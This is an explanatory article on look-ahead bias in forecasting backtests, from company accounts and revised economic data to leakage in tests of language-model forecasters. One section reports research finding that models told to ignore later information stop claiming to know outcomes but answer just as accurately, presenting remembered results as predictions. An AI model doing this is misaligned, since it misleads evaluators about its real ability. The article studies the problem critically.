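# Look-ahead bias and the evaluation of AI forecasting systems

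## What is look-ahead bias, and how are forecasts tested?

Look-ahead bias is the error in a test result that comes from using information that was unavailable at the time of the supposed forecast. It occurs when people test a forecasting method on past data. For example, an investor checking how a share-picking rule would have performed since 1990 might unknowingly use a figure that was not yet available on the day of a trade. This usually makes the method look better than it is. Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, describe a simulation in which investors trade on a company's earnings starting on the last day of the financial period, before the company has published them.

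Researchers in finance and economics have struggled with this error for decades. It now appears in a new form in tests of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train on enormous amounts of text. Researchers ask LLMs for the probabilities of future events, and some have reported that LLMs match or beat human forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that such results are hard to trust, partly because information from after the forecast date can enter the test in so many ways.

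### Backtests and live tests

In a live test, researchers ask a forecaster about events that have not happened yet, record the answers, and score them once the outcomes are known. Live tests cannot suffer from look-ahead bias, since there is no outcome to leak, and Paleka and colleagues call them the gold standard. However, the outcomes can take months or years to arrive. That is too slow for a developer who wants to know whether this week's version of a system forecasts better than last week's, and who will probably have replaced both before the results are in.

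So researchers often backtest instead. They pick a past date, restrict the forecaster to what people knew then, and ask about later events whose outcomes are now known. They can score the forecasts immediately, but the score is meaningful only if the forecaster has no access to information from after that date.

The as-of date is the past date at which the forecaster's information is supposed to stop. The resolution date is the day the outcome settles the question. An LLM forecaster also has a training cutoff, which is the date its developer says its training data end.

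Suppose the as-of date is 1 June 2024 and the question is who will win the US presidential election on 5 November. A model with a training cutoff in October 2023 has seen no text about the result, and the tester has to supply the news from then until June. With a cutoff in August 2024 the training text still lacks the result, but it covers Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race in July, which nobody could have known about on 1 June. With a cutoff in 2025 the training text includes the winner's name. (Developers publish cutoffs to tell users where a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees.)

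### Scoring a probability

Most forecasts in this field are probabilities, and the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

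Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. So over many questions where the available information supports 80% and no more, 0.16 is the best average a forecaster can expect without seeing the outcomes. If the forecaster has seen the outcomes of a quarter of those questions and answers them with certainty, the expected average falls to 0.12. A forecaster could not expect to reach that level in live use, and readers can't tell from the score alone where the improvement came from.

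Scores also depend on the questions. For a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b, the expected score is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues consider a question set split evenly between the two. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who has no special skill on the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore not very informative.

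### Company accounts

Look-ahead bias is easier to see in the older literature, which doesn't involve LLMs. One well-known case concerns the price-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its earnings per share. From 1960 onwards, a series of studies found that shares with low ratios later earned higher returns. Many researchers took their accounting figures from Compustat, a standard database of company accounts. Databases of this kind list a year's earnings under that year, regardless of when the company published them.

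A backtester who ranks companies on 31 December by that year's earnings is using numbers that may not come out until March. A company with surprisingly good earnings looks cheap in the ranking, because December's share price does not yet reflect the news. The price rises when the news arrives, and the backtester credits the gain to the rule of buying cheap shares.

Banz and Breen (1986) measured the effect of look-ahead bias by running the same tests on two databases, the standard Compustat one and another free of both look-ahead bias and the bias from choosing companies with hindsight. Portfolio returns differed significantly between the two, enough to change the conclusion of a hypothesis test. According to Anderson and Brooks (2006), in *The Long-Term Price-Earnings Ratio*, Banz and Breen built the second database from the Compustat tapes for 1974 to 1981, so that it matched the companies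 and figures investors had at the time. In that database, small companies still earned higher returns, but the price-earnings effect was no longer significant.

The bias was large enough to overturn a result in one sample, but that does not show that it produced the whole price-earnings effect. The sample covered only eight years, and Jaffe, Keim and Westerfield (1989) attributed the conflicting findings to effects that grow and shrink over time. Anderson and Brooks left a four-month gap between the end of the earnings year and the purchase of shares, and still found a 6% difference in annual returns between the cheapest and most expensive tenths of British companies from 1975 onwards.

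A time lag corrects for late publication but not for restatement, where a company changes figures it has already published. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), which the energy company filed with the US securities regulator that November, cut its net income for 1999 from $893 million to $643 million, and for 2000 from $979 million to $847 million. Earnings per share for 1999 fell from $1.10 to $0.79. The share price had peaked at nearly $90 in August 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. At $90, an investor that month would have calculated a price-earnings ratio of about 82. A backtester who uses the restated figure gets about 114, and might avoid Enron because of accounting errors the company had not yet admitted. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers, according to S&P Capital IQ, which sells as-published data. It also reports that backtests on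 as-published figures give significantly different results from backtests on restated figures with a time lag.

### Companies that vanish from the data

Survivorship bias arises when a data set contains only the companies or funds that still exist at the end of the period. Because the failures have dropped out, the average performance of those that remain is too high. In a database of about 26,900 listed US companies from 1926 to 2006, Daniel and colleagues found that, on average, a quarter of the companies had dropped out after 3.3 years and three quarters after 14 years.

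The main experiment compares two portfolios. Each puts $1, in equal parts, into 500 companies on 1 January 2001 and holds them until 29 December 2006. The first portfolio uses the members of the S&P 500 share index at the start of the period. The second, the hindsight portfolio, uses the members at the end, a list that nobody had in 2001. The first portfolio returned 2.3% a year and the hindsight portfolio 6.4%, which over six years turns $1 into roughly $1.15 and $1.45. The hindsight portfolio also had a higher return per unit of risk (the Sharpe ratio), at 0.4 against 0.1.

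Both portfolios weight their companies equally, so the gap comes from the membership list. Companies whose shares collapse tend to leave the index, and companies that have grown a lot tend to join it, so the final list leaves out many losers and adds winners. Daniel and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the 500 largest US companies in eight ten-year periods from 1926 onwards. The bias reached 8% a year, although in the first two decades the difference in average returns was too small to distinguish from chance.

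Even careful analysts could make this mistake, because most of the standard professional databases of the time, including Bloomberg and Reuters, did not record how index membership had changed. An analyst who downloaded "the S&P 500" got the current list. A database that includes companies that no longer exist can still have the wrong prices for them. Anderson and Brooks noticed that Datastream, their source for prices, often left a bankrupt company's shares frozen at the last traded price. They set those prices to zero by hand and counted the investment as a total loss.

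### Revised statistics and data vintages

Governments revise economic statistics for years after first publishing them, and sometimes change how they calculate a series. The US index of leading indicators combines several series, such as new orders, housing permits and share prices, that tend to turn before the wider economy. On a chart drawn in the 1990s, the index falls ahead of every recession since the late 1940s. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) examines the index as the Commerce Department printed it in September 1974. It was still rising ten months into a recession that had begun in November 1973. The department later revised the underlying data and, more importantly, changed how it calculated the index. In the December 1989 version, the index gives a clear warning in the same months of 1973 and 1974.

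Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, turned this into a formal test. They forecast output from the provisional and partly revised figures that forecasters had at each date. Their forecasts were substantially less accurate than those in the usual tests on revised data.

Later studies have been more favorable to the index. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, found that the versions published at the time improved real-time forecasts one to six months ahead. They worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, and they used a different model and a broader measure of economic activity as the target. They also conceded that the 1996 change of components had removed two false alarms, so some fitting to the past is hard to rule out. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators*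 (2011), which also used real-time data, reports significant predictive ability for industrial production over 1989–2009. The index is therefore probably of some use, though tests on the revised series could not have established that.

The standard remedy is to store data as they stood on each date, in snapshots that economists call vintages. In the early 1990s Croushore and Tom Stark, a colleague at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, kept meeting modellers who claimed to beat the bank's survey of professional forecasters. The modellers had used revised data, which the professionals did not have when they made their forecasts. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes the eight years the pair then spent searching old publications, much of it to work out which figures had been public on which day. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for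 Macroeconomists* is still in use and is updated every month.

A corner of it, from Croushore, shows how it works. The figures are US real output in billions of constant dollars.

| Quarter | As of November 1965 | As of February 1966 | As of May 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, third | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 |
| 1965, fourth | not yet published | 621.7 | 624.4 |
| 1966, first | not yet published | not yet published | 633.8 |

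A backtest with an as-of date in February 1966 may use the February column but none to its right. Revisions can be much larger than these. The growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 was initially published as 5.2% a year, but had been revised to 9.6% by 1981 and to 4.9% by 2004. The tester therefore has to choose a vintage for the outcome as well as for the inputs. A forecast of 5% for that quarter misses the initial figure by 0.2 percentage points and the 1981 figure by 4.6.

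### What a language model changes

Vintages work because a conventional forecasting model is easy to rebuild. In a simple case the forecast is a weighted sum of recent values:

forecast of Yₜ = μ + φ₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚYₜ₋ₚ

Croushore lists three ways later data can alter such a forecast: by changing the values of Y, the estimated coefficients μ and φ, or the choice of model, such as the number of past values p. An economist with the September 1974 column can quickly put in the old values and re-estimate the coefficients. It is harder to keep later knowledge from influencing the choice of model, because the economist knows about the recession and may favour a model that would have predicted it.

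An LLM's developer sets its billions of coefficients using text that runs up to the training cutoff. Even if a tester gives the model the exact September 1974 column, the coefficients still reflect fifty years of writing about the recession. Re-estimating them without that writing requires training a new model only on text from before the forecast date. Some researchers have done this, but at a much smaller scale than the leading commercial systems.

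Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) encountered this problem in *Reading or Remembering?* even though they dated their inputs carefully. They had LLMs read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, and used the readings to forecast growth and inflation. They dated each document by its release, took the economic data for each forecast from a single Philadelphia Fed vintage, and scored the result against the first published estimate. But most LLMs used for this kind of work learned from text written after the documents they read. Given a statement from 2021, such a model may draw on later reports that inflation rose in 2022, even if the statement is dated correctly.

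## How does later information get into tests of AI forecasters?

Later information can get into a backtest through a model's memory of its training text. It can also get in through web search, which most forecasting systems use to find news, because the search may return pages written or edited after the as-of date. Sometimes a forecaster can also deduce the answer from the fact that the tester was able to include the question.

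### What models remember

It is hard to prove that an LLM is remembering rather than forecasting. If it correctly predicts that a company will do well, it may have read about the company's results, or it may be good at judging companies. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right. Once a model has seen the outcomes in training, both explanations fit any forecast it makes.

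Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for later information by checking whether a model mentioned things that nobody could have predicted. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave the opening of each call to Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, and asked it for the company's risks in 2020, telling it to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist when the calls took place, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0%, compared with 2.2% when they used calls from 2018 and asked about risks in 2019.

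Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Llama 2 received biographies of the two leading candidates and had to name the more likely winner. Even in races decided by two percentage points or less, it was right 70–80% of the time. Political scientists commonly treat the winners of such close races as random. If so, a forecaster without later information should be right about half the time. A model that passes both tests may still have some leakage.

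Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured memory more directly. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff in October 2023, for economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points from 1990 to September 2023 and 0.26 points over the next 17 months. Its answers for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index were off by an average of 0.6% over 8,488 trading days before the cutoff and 17% afterwards. When shown a day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal without the date, GPT-4o named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before the cutoff and 21% of the time for days after it.

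Language models recall some data series much more accurately than others. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US figures. For the 2010s, its root mean square error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment, 1.07 for output growth and 2.6 for growth in industrial production. The model tracked booms and recessions well but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

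The model also mixed up first-published and revised figures. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first published figure for output growth, its answers were best described as a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the first figure and one third on the revised one. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known the later revisions, so a model asked to play that forecaster has slightly too much information even when it has not memorized the outcome. Crane and colleagues also found signs that surprises in one quarter influenced the model's figure for the quarter before. They call this evidence preliminary because the effect appeared only when they controlled for other variables.

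### Telling a model to forget

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model to ignore everything after the as-of date. In Sarkar and Vafa's test, this instruction reduced the share of answers that mentioned COVID-19 from 12.2% to 6.8%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether US output growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter. They found no sign of forgetting. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it, but only 40% for the handful of quarters after its actual training cutoff. They argue that lower accuracy would not have proved forgetting, because a model might retain the outcomes and merely imitate a worse forecaster.

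Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the instruction on a larger scale. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Models choose among a few candidate answers, and when the answers are numbers, they are close together. A model could often answer correctly by repeating the previous month's value, so Qian and colleagues removed such cases and measured knowledge on the remaining 1,340 facts. GPT-5 got 76% of these right, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

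They also asked each question with every value listed twice, once as an "I know" option and once as an "I do not know" option that offered the value as a guess. GPT-5 chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the 2,226 facts. When it chose an "I do not know" option, it could still recall the right value 61% of the time, judging by its answers to the plain questions. For example, it chose an "I do not know" option for Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but the guess it selected, $55.51, was correct.

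Finally, Qian and colleagues asked for predictions with and without a declared date, such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023".

| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, with date | Correct, no date | Correct, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

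With the declared date, three of the four models almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but accuracy barely changed in any of the four. If anything, the instruction makes leakage harder to notice, because the model presents remembered outcomes as predictions.

Removing the facts a model labels as known doesn't solve this. Among the facts GPT-5 labeled as unknown, it answered correctly 75% of the time for those from before its knowledge cutoff and 33% of the time for later ones. FinDendro covers only US financial data and multiple-choice answers, and Qian and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they give free-form answers or probabilities. A tester would need evidence that the instruction works in that setting before relying on it.

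### Stated training cutoffs

Testers can limit their questions to events after the model's training cutoff. But the cutoff a developer publishes may apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to Sarkar and Vafa, Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022, while the data for its later tuning ran until July 2023.

Companies can also add newer facts through the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported prompt for Anthropic's chatbot that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

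They also tried to get GPT-4o to give information from after its stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had no information about such a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a good guess, since by October the press was already discussing a possible visit.

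A stated cutoff can also be later than the date when a model's knowledge ends. Llama 3.3's accuracy on FinDendro fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023, while GPT-5's knowledge ended in the quarter its developer had stated. Crane and colleagues found that, on most of the series they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff. They suggest that less text about those months existed when the developer collected the training data, because books and academic papers take time to appear.

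A model's knowledge tends to fade rather than stop on a given day. A model whose average accuracy on later events is at chance may still know a few that were heavily reported, and people write forecasting questions about that kind of event.

### Search results

Backtesters often let the system search the web for news from after the model's cutoff, with the search engine's date filter set to the as-of date. The filter relies on the date the search engine has for a page, but the page's text may be newer than that date.

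*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Google. One question, with an as-of date in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned an article from 2016 whose text contained no later information, but a box of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

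Checking the dates printed on pages doesn't reliably keep out later information. One page listed 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

Unedited pages can also leak later information, because today's search engine selects and ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Articles that predicted a war may also rank higher once the war has happened, giving a forecaster who reads the top results a distorted picture of what people thought beforehand. Outsiders can't rerun the 2018 search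 engine to compare, and Paleka and colleagues present such cases as strongly suspected rather than certain leaks.

To find out how common leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and the site combines them into a crowd forecast. They searched Google with the date filter set to the day each question opened, and collected 38,879 pages. An LLM then rated how much each page gave away. For 71% of the questions at least one page contained a major clue from after the as-of date, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer directly. Only about 3% of the pages contained a major clue and about 1% the answer, but with roughly a hundred pages per question, most searches turned up at least one bad page. (The LLM's ratings exactly matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, so the shares are approximate.)

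El Lahib and colleagues also tested how leaked information affects forecasts, using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, the model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer. The difference would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which a page gave away the answer, and they showed the model no clean pages alongside the leaky ones. The clean pages barely helped, since the model scored 0.244 without any pages.

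Leaks were more common for older questions. For those opened in 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of the pages contained some later information, relevant or not, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. This is a problem for backtests that cover a long period, because they include older questions.

### Questions that give away the answer

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the last route with the question "Will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100?", which somebody might have asked in 2021. She was born in April 1926, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before April 2026, whereas a "no" would be certain as soon as she died.

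If a tester in 2025 collects questions from 2021 whose answers are already known, the question about the Queen can be included only if its answer is no. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore give it a probability of zero, without knowing anything about the Queen's health or any event after 2021.

For questions about whether something will happen before a distant deadline, the deduction is usually the opposite, that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If a tester already had the answer in early 2024, it had to be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036.

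They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset from 2024 had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had resolved by August 2024. These figures count all the questions that allow the deduction, whether or not a model made it.

A different bias arises when researchers write the questions after the events, usually by having an LLM turn news articles into questions that somebody could have asked earlier. News mostly covers things that happened, and rarely reports that an unlikely event didn't happen, so the answers tend to be yes unless the researchers add altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer. Even with such additions, weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues generated from news.

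Many of these questions are also too specific. One was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that before the event, so the details suggest that it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are like this, though they admit the judgment is subjective.

Survivorship bias also occurs here. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it. A question that would have been sensible in 2024, such as what the company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, therefore never enters the dataset, even though the correct answer is $0.

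### Two claims from 2024

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) presented a system that searches for news, has LLMs reason about it, and combines their forecasts. The 914 test questions came from five forecasting platforms and all opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' stated cutoffs. The system's Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for GPT-4 without the search system.

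Halawi and colleagues' system did slightly better than the crowd, at 0.240 (standard error 0.005) against 0.247 (0.004), when the crowd was uncertain, the forecast was early, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. All three conditions held for 22% of the forecasts. The original abstract described the system as surpassing the crowd "in some settings", which became "in a certain relaxed setting" in the published version.

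Halawi and colleagues tried to limit leakage. For example, they simulated forecasts at several dates while each question was open, and spaced those dates according to the question's planned closing date. Spacing them by the actual resolution date would have hinted at the answer, since early resolution often means that the event happened. But they still relied on date-limited news searches, and at least 3.8% of the questions in their dataset resolved early. Both problems would tend to help the system rather than the crowd, which made its forecasts at the time. The finding that the system was behind the crowd overall is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

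The company FutureSearch reviewed several such papers that September in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, and declared a conflict of interest because it builds AI forecasting systems. The review praises the work of Halawi and colleagues but objects to how they summarized it. They had treated a difference of 0.02 in Brier score as a large margin, and their system trailed the crowd by 0.03.

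Halawi and colleagues' test is also out of date. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the live test ForecastBench, points out that the latest models already had training cutoffs after the test's questions had resolved. Newer models may therefore have learned the answers in training.

Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on GPT-4o, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. Another version of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, reports that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 Metaculus questions, plus or minus 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. By "superhuman" the researchers meant roughly as accurate as the crowd, which is usually better than any individual in it. They said they were not claiming that the bot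 was superior in every respect.

One test of GPT-4o as a forecaster guarded against leakage with the model's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023, a date limit on the articles it could read, and a filter for articles that obviously contained later information. One question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for that subject, limiting results to before October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024.

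FutureSearch raised similar concerns about contamination. It also pointed out that the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that was applied to the bot's probabilities but not to the crowd's. Before the adjustment, the bot's Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Afterwards it was 0.0934.

Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. This informal check casts serious doubt on the claim that the bot matched the crowd, but it doesn't show how much of the original result came from memory, search or the choice of questions.

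## Can leakage in a backtest be measured or removed?

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, it may remember them. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) applied this check to LLM-based trading systems that chose among five large technology shares. A system using DeepSeek 3.2, with a cutoff in July 2024, beat a buy-and-hold portfolio by 20.7 percentage points between April and September 2021. In the second half of 2024, it trailed buy-and-hold by 1.0 point.

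Some of the drop, which Benhenda treats as a measure of look-ahead bias, may come from differences between the two periods. A simple rule that bought whichever shares had done worst recently also lost 10.8 points relative to buy-and-hold between the periods, even though it could not have memorized any outcomes.

### Why the usual check fails

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran the check on questions where leakage should have been impossible. They gave five leading models questions from the archive of the live test ForecastBench, all of which resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an older and a newer half and compared the model's Brier scores with the crowd's on each half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061. A tester using the usual check would have wrongly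 concluded that these four models remembered the outcomes, which were not yet known when their training ended.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model's training data is more relevant to events shortly after its cutoff than to events a year later, and this advantage is legitimate.

They also prove that a backtest alone cannot separate skill, recency and leakage. Suppose a model averages a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff. Without leakage, it may still have scored 0.10, or it may have scored 0.18 and gained the other 0.08 by remembering outcomes. The forecasts could be the same in both cases, so adding questions would measure the 0.10 more precisely without showing how much of the score is due to leakage. Scores on questions from after the cutoff don't show this either, because recency can change the leakage-free score by an unknown amount. Without further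 assumptions, leakage in this example could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.90.

A model that scores equally well on questions from before and after its training cutoff may still have leakage. Without remembered outcomes, it might score worse on the older questions.

### How much a partial memory helps

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

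forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it fully recalls the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. If b₀ is the honest Brier score, the leaked score is therefore (1 − w)² × b₀, and the improvement is:

gain = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Take an event that happens, to which the model would honestly have given a probability of 0.4:

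| w | Forecast | Brier score | Gain | Share of the gain from full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 100% |

A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth gives three quarters of the gain from full recall, because halving an error cuts its square to a quarter. If the forecast without leakage had been 0.9 for an event that happened, full recall would have improved the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most for outcomes that were surprising and that the training text covered well. The share of test questions a model might have seen is a poor measure of how much leakage has improved its score.

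The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast toward the correct answer. A model that has partly memorized a misleading report could do worse than a forecaster with no leaked information.

### Using an outside reference

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, and the simpler is the model's training cutoff. A model's forecasting skill should change gradually over time, but its knowledge of outcomes ends at the cutoff. If its errors suddenly increase for questions that resolved just after the cutoff, the size of the jump measures the leakage just before it. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

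The jump can understate leakage on older questions because the training data contain little text about the final weeks before the cutoff, and because some outcomes are practically certain before they become official.

The other source is a second, "clean" model whose training ended before any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 on older questions and 0.18 on newer ones, while the clean model scores 0.17 and 0.19. The clean model's change of 0.02 cannot come from leakage. If the tested model's score would also have changed by 0.02 without leakage, the remaining 0.04 of its 0.06 change is leakage, and its corrected score on the older questions is 0.16.

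The clean model can be a worse forecaster overall, as long as recency affects it in the same way as the model being tested. Recency may have hardly any effect on a weak model, and the tester then mistakes its effect on the tested model for leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed this when they tested Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba. They found no significant leakage with GPT-5 as the clean model, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

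### Planting the answers

Zhang and Stadie also planted leakage themselves to test their methods against a known answer. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of extra text each, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics without stating them. Both copies gained similar knowledge of recent events, but only one could learn the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie randomly varied the number of documents per question across 988 questions.

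For questions without documents, the two copies' Brier scores differed by only 0.003. A single document stating the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well, though it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

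The jump method found the leakage at the right date but overestimated it, giving 0.052 when the true average gain was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The model started leaning towards "no" in general, which hurt its forecasts on later questions and made the jump larger. The method is therefore better at showing that leakage exists than at measuring it. The experiment used only one base model and added the documents after the model's main training, so these numbers may differ for other models or training setups.

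### Results on commercial and open models

Zhang and Stadie found no significant jumps at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when compared with other recent models. Using GPT-5 as the clean model, they also found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious.

These results do not rule out leakage. The smallest effect the jump tests could reliably detect was 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, and for the clean-model comparisons it was 0.046 to 0.098. In the planting experiment, sixteen documents per question improved the score by about 0.04, which these tests would probably not detect. The comparison for Qwen3.5 was also weaker because its developer gives only a year for the cutoff. The model might therefore have seen outcomes on both sides of the date tested, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out.

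The jump method works on some commercial models. On dated programming problems, where earlier researchers had documented contamination, it showed drops of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each model's cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie also found a signal for GPT-5.5 when they switched to comparing it with forecasts that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes existed. These forecasts, which ForecastBench keeps, cannot contain leakage. Relative to them, GPT-5.5's performance dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), while the largest change at dates without a cutoff was 0.048. But only 60 questions fell in the 90 days before the cutoff, compared with 339 in the 90 days after, and the original comparison gave a change of only 0.034. GPT-5.5 probably remembered some outcomes from shortly before its cutoff, but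 it's unclear how much this helped.

### Asking what the model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test directly whether a model remembers past outcomes. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score is the probability the model gives to "up" plus the probability it gives to "down".

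In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose roughly 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Average recall scores were well above zero in the years before the model's December 2023 cutoff and fell almost to zero in 2024.

Gao and colleagues then test whether the model forecasts better where it recalls more. In one task, the model reads a headline and predicts the next day's share price move. For headlines from before the cutoff, a prediction one step more positive was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. This gap widened by 0.067 points, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. In another task, predicting companies' investment from earnings calls, the corresponding increase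 was about 12%.

The link between recall and accuracy disappeared after the cutoff, as Gao and colleagues expected, but recall scores were so low by then that there was little variation to test.

The method needs few resources and applies to a specific forecasting task, but it doesn't produce a corrected score. It also relies on the model's self-reported knowledge, which Qian and colleagues found unreliable in both GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. Still, the recall score does detect some memorization. Without any headline, the model's recalled direction predicted returns, but only on days when the score was high.

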